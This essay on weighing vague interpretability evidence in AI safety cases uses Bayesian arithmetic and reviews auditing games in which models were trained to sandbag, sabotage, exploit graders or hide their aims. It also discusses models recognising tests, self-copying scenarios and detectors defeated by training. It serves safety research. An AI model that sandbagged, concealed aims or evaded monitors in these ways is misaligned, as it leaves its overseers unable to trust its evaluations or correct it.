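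In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different section of an earlier report, about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

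Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers don't have to trust the investigators' judgement. For a finding about features, that would mean publishing the texts that activate each feature, the results for every control direction and the rate of misbehaviour in each condition. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets will prevent complete openness.

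### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a case that needs no evidence about a model's internals. They argued that a model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, if it lacks two skills, getting around oversight and reasoning about itself and its situation. Five tests measure the first skill and eleven measure the second. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either.

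The argument clearly fails if a model does well on the tests. By comparison, no agreed result would show that an "avoiding suspicion" feature has the wrong name. But the argument has two weaknesses: a model might deliberately do badly on the tests, and the argument stops working as models improve. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic also stops working as models improve.

Stephen Barrett led an external review of DeepMind's case in 2026. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) then used the case in an exercise about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The company's robots work alongside people, so sabotaged code could injure someone. The analysis raised three timing problems. The company may respond too slowly after it detects sabotage, the model's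 abilities may grow during the period the safety claim covers, and faulty code may already be in products that customers own.

Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the people who approve a system understand the argument for its safety. Every such argument contains simplifications, and whoever makes the argument should show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. A feature's name, such as "concealment", is one such simplification. The decision-maker should also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. For Mythos Preview, one entry might be that nobody knows whether the concealment features would respond to a form of concealment absent from the autoencoder's training texts. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

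## Weighing a vague but consistent description in a safety case

A developer's safety case might contain the sentence "The features active during testing are consistent with a model that is trying to help its users." This invented sentence is vague, nothing else in the case contradicts it, and it may well be true. A decision-maker can work out how much weight it deserves in five steps:

1. Identify the claim that the description has to support.
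2. Ask how likely the same description would be if that claim were false.
3. Estimate this probability from models in which researchers have planted a known flaw.
4. Allow for dependence between this finding and the others.
5. List what would defeat the argument.

The first step is necessary because the sentence could support several claims. It is decent evidence that the model has features that respond to helpful text, but that is not enough reason to deploy it. The claim that matters for deployment is that the model has no hidden aim that would lead it to cause serious harm. In the example below, a "flawed" model has such an aim and a "sound" one does not.

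### How far a finding should move the risk

All the numbers in this example are invented. One model in ten is flawed, so the risk before anyone looks inside is 10%. Researchers would write the reassuring description for 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 models, that means 855 of the 900 sound ones and 80 of the 100 flawed ones, so the risk for a model with this description is

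> 80 / (80 + 855) = 8.6%

A sharper test also passes 95% of sound models but only 10% of flawed ones. The chance that a model that passes is flawed is then 10 / (10 + 855), or 1.2%.

| Finding | Share of sound models with it | Share of flawed models with it | Risk if it appears | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague description | 95% | 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Pass on the sharper test | 95% | 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

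Both findings fit sound models equally well, so the difference between 8.6% and 1.2% comes entirely from how often flawed models produce each finding. A developer who reports only that the evidence fits a sound model has left out the most important number, which is how likely a flawed model would be to produce the same evidence. METR (2026) made a similar objection when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

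Behavioural tests can have the same weakness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios in which a model has an unnecessary opportunity to weaken a control over itself. Several models scored a perfect 0 in the scenario about copying themselves elsewhere. Their transcripts showed that they never considered it, because they had not noticed that a planned shutdown would interrupt their work. A model with harmful aims and the same blind spot would also have scored 0.

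### Claims, evidence and defeaters

In safety engineering, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. As far as possible, the narrower claims should guarantee the one above them. If they guarantee it only under some condition, such as "these are the only hazards", the safety case must state that condition as a separate claim and support it, which makes doubts harder to overlook.

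Evidence in this framework has to discriminate between a claim *C* and its negation, ¬*C*. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two measures of how well evidence *E* does this. The statistician I. J. Good developed the first from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, and the second comes from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

> log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)]
>
> [P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | ¬*C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | ¬*C*)]

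Both measures are zero when the evidence is equally likely either way. With natural logarithms, the vague description scores 0.17 on the first measure and the sharper test scores 2.25. On the second, which runs from −1 to 1, they score 0.09 and 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these numbers, since a rough judgement of "low", "medium" or "high" is often enough to expose weak evidence. In their example, engineers check an automated test-marker against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, this seemingly strong check provides no evidence about how the marker handles the new ones. The same problem can arise with a feature that researchers validated on an earlier version of a model.

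A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, while a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. It helps to separate what someone measured from what they infer, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, do. For a language model, the measured claim might be that features labelled "deceptive planning" stayed below a threshold in 10,000 test conversations. The useful claim is that the model was not planning to deceive anyone. The measurement can be flawless and the inference still fail, for example if:

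- the features respond to text about deception and not to the model's own plans
- the model recognised the tests and behaved differently
- later training changed what the features respond to
- the developer trained the model until the features went quiet
- researchers chose the labels after seeing which features were active

These are all undercutting defeaters. A transcript in which the model concealed an action would be a rebutting defeater. For each defeater, the author has to either show that it doesn't apply, change the system or the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt that someone has knowingly accepted.

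Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion. This is a quick way to spot a vague description. A model whose goal was to gain its developer's trust before causing harm would also have features "consistent with a model that is trying to help its users", so that description could appear unchanged in the countercase.

### Measuring detection with planted flaws

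Nobody has a large collection of models whose hidden aims arose naturally, so researchers make their own. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret flaw, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The result therefore doesn't show what auditors could learn from a model's features alone.

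Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it. An agent with interpretability tools and access to training data solved the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Both the tools and the data were important for success. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on other games.

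In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of an open Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but reduced it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average.

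These success rates give only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test could not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. The rates still limit how much a clean result could lower the estimated risk. Suppose an audit missed flaws as often as the agent did and never raised a false alarm. A clean result would then reduce a 10% risk to 6.7% with conversation alone and to 4.5% with the best tool. False alarms would make the reduction smaller.

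Two experiments also included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in tests to hide an ability. Two of their five models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless, but the researchers had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

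At first, the auditors could not train the models. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and concluded that only one model, Cedar, was fit for deployment. Cedar was in fact a sandbagger. They also flagged the other sandbagger, but were most suspicious of its results on a test where it was not underperforming. Probes for deception would have improved their verdicts somewhat, but the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

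In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example could restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed Cedar. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had better results with an easier problem. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five models correctly.

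| Audit | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, before training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage, researcher with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The samples are too small to establish either rate precisely. At the 95% level, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and flagging neither of two sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses at most 10% of flaws, as the sharper test in the invented example does, researchers would need to plant at least 29 flaws and catch every one. The flaws would also have to be varied, because catching 29 copies of one easy flaw would show little about whether the test catches other kinds.

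### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues built also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

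The bias could be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about when to fail a test. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to, and auditors could find its plans in its written reasoning. It might also adapt when someone tried to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

Detection rates don't transfer well even between planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in several ways. Average success across their tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Because the training method can more than halve the detection rate for the same behaviours, a developer can't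 assume that the rate for an unknown natural flaw will be close to either figure.

A safety case can still use the measured rates if its author explicitly claims that natural flaws resemble the planted ones and works out what happens if that claim is partly false. The sharper test passes 10% of models with planted flaws. If only half of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and the test passes models with the other half as often as it passes sound models, then it passes 52.5% of all flawed models. A pass then reduces the risk that a model is flawed from 10% to 5.8%, instead of to 1.2%.

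### Ten findings from one method

A developer may have ten vague but reassuring findings, each of which appears in 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. If the findings are independent, each one multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.8/0.95, and all ten together would lower the risk from 10% to about 2%. But if the ten findings always appear together, the last nine add nothing, and the risk falls only to 8.6%.

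Findings about features are rarely independent, since they often come from the same sparse autoencoder, the same labelling model and the same test conversations. Suppose that in 75% of flawed models the autoencoder has no feature for the harmful aim. In those models, each finding looks reassuring 95% of the time, just as in a sound model. In the other 25%, each looks reassuring only 35% of the time. The average across flawed models is still 80%, so one reassuring finding reduces the risk to 8.6% as before. Ten reduce it to 7.7%, and a thousand would reduce it no further, because the method can't distinguish the first group of flawed models from sound ones. The developer would do better to add a second method that is unlikely to miss the same flaws.

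Bloomfield and Rushby treat dependence in a similar way. Suppose each of two findings would justify 49% confidence in a claim on its own. If the findings are independent, they justify 74% together. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. When the overlap is unknown, the cautious choice is the confidence that the strongest finding justifies on its own.

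The calculation changes when an argument needs every step to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a case about cyberattacks that had seven such steps. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each step. If six steps reached that level and the seventh rested on a vague description that justified only 80%, confidence in the conclusion would be about 77%. Strengthening the other six could never raise it above 80%. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending multiplying confidence levels for general use, because it gives large arguments a very low score whatever their structure. They still consider it right when each step depends on the others, so an author has to decide which kind of argument the description belongs to before multiplying.

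### Coherent accounts of flawed models

Vague findings usually form a consistent story, and readers may find that consistency persuasive. In their August 2026 proposal, Barrett and colleagues treat coherence as only one of several requirements. They draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding must also be grounded in fact. An argument for deployment should therefore be coherent, be tied to evidence from trustworthy sources, and use only simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. It should also be compared with knowledge from outside the project.

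The invented sentence about a helpful model easily meets the first requirement. It is partly based on fact, since the activations are real measurements, but only a label may connect them to the word "help". That label may be accurate enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for justifying the model's release.

Coherence is weak evidence partly because vague statements rarely contradict each other. Suppose the developer adds that features for "attention to oversight" were active. This is consistent with a model that respects its overseers and with one that is planning around them. If the features had been inactive, the developer could have said that the model behaves well without thinking about being watched. If researchers can produce a coherent account for 95% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones, having such an account lowers the probability that the model is flawed only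 from 10% to 9.5%.

Agreement between statements is also weaker evidence when they share a source. Two witnesses who tell the same story are much less convincing if they prepared it together, and ten feature descriptions written by one language model with the same instructions are closer to that case than to independent testimony. Barrett and colleagues add that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. A contradiction between statements is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

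Barrett and colleagues call the dangerous form "pathological coherence", which people achieve by leaving out whatever doesn't fit. They suggest asking whether the people making a case have excluded awkward facts, smoothed over expert disagreement, drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly or absorbed anomalies too easily. In their trial, the comparison with outside knowledge was especially useful. Their case for the fictional robotics company had seemed coherent, but when they checked it against British guidance on insider threats, they found that they had not considered whether the AI agent might influence employees.

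The team's doubts kept them from making a convincing case for deploying the agent as first planned, so they changed the decision to whether to invest in better controls and gather evidence for a later deployment. A vague internal finding can be good enough for that kind of decision.

### Warnings and reassurances

In the invented example, finding the vague description lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 8.6%, but not finding it raises the estimate to 31%. Its absence is more informative because it is rare in sound models and four times as common in flawed ones.

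Releasing a dangerous model is also a worse mistake than investigating a safe one. Suppose the developer releases a model only if the risk is below 2%, and starts a special investigation if it is above 20%. Failing to write the reassuring description is then a reason to investigate, even though succeeding would not be enough to permit release. The developer can stop an unnecessary investigation after losing some time and money, but may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model. Few people would therefore set the two thresholds at the same level, though they may disagree about the exact numbers.

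False alarms still cause problems. Out of 1,000 models in the example, the description would be absent for 20 flawed ones and 45 sound ones, so 69% of investigations would find nothing wrong. Some of these investigations would delay useful products, and staff who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

They also draw attention away from real problems. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, one tool changed a model's activations to make it more honest. It often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly marked suspicious behaviour in individual transcripts of the other two, but when it summarised thousands of transcripts, this evidence was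 lost among many lesser oddities. The human researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

A developer who responds to a warning by training the model until the suspicious feature stops activating might hide the flaw without removing it. Taylor and colleagues did not let the team that built their models train them against internal detectors, because earlier research had shown that such training can defeat the detectors. Once a developer has trained against a feature, its inactivity is likely in both sound and flawed models, so it no longer provides much reassurance. A better response is to test the suspicion more sharply, such as by predicting which actions will change when the feature is suppressed.

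### Three policies for internal evidence

One policy is to keep vague descriptions out of safety cases. This policy is easy to enforce, and such descriptions barely change the estimated risk anyway. A reader who sees several pages about a model's good intentions may also give them far more weight than they deserve. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* provides some support for caution. It lists mechanistic evidence as one type of evidence, but argues that nobody can yet explain the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so arguments that require understanding each component can't be fully applied to them.

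A complete ban on vague descriptions in safety cases would exclude warnings as well as reassurances, and a developer could use it as an excuse not to publish bad news. The ban is more defensible if it applies only to evidence that supports deployment and developers must still disclose unexplained warnings.

Another policy is to admit the descriptions as weak support or as leads. As support, a description should change the estimated risk only as much as its measured rates justify, which is not at all if nobody has measured them. Some evidence supports using descriptions as leads. In one group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about particular policies, and the answers revealed the bias. The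 agent based its conclusion on those answers, so the feature labels didn't need to be exact.

That was a favourable case, and three other tools did better on the same models, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was directly related to the model's habit of writing code that only passed the tests. The agent failed to turn this lead into the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit.

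A third policy is to judge internal methods by what they achieve on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in 2025 that the interpretability team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It starts with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and develops more complex ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach by citing Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple changes to activations worked better than complex methods. Shlegeris had reached a similar view after causal scrubbing.

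*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less it may reflect the goal it represents. With planted flaws, for example, a tool could become very good at detecting traces of extra training without getting better at finding natural flaws. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will become useful. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in advance by its practical results. This is a good argument for funding basic research into how networks work, but it doesn't make an untested description stronger evidence in a safety case today.

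The practical-task policy has a clear advantage for a safety case because its experiments produce the rates that a decision-maker needs. A tool with good rates can support a claim without a correct explanation of how it works, but its record covers only the flaws and conditions that people have tested. To rely on it elsewhere, a developer needs some reason to expect that it will keep working. A precise explanation of what the tool detects could provide that reason by predicting where the tool will fail, and researchers could check those predictions before release. A vague description makes no such predictions, so it doesn't justify relying on the tool in untested cases.
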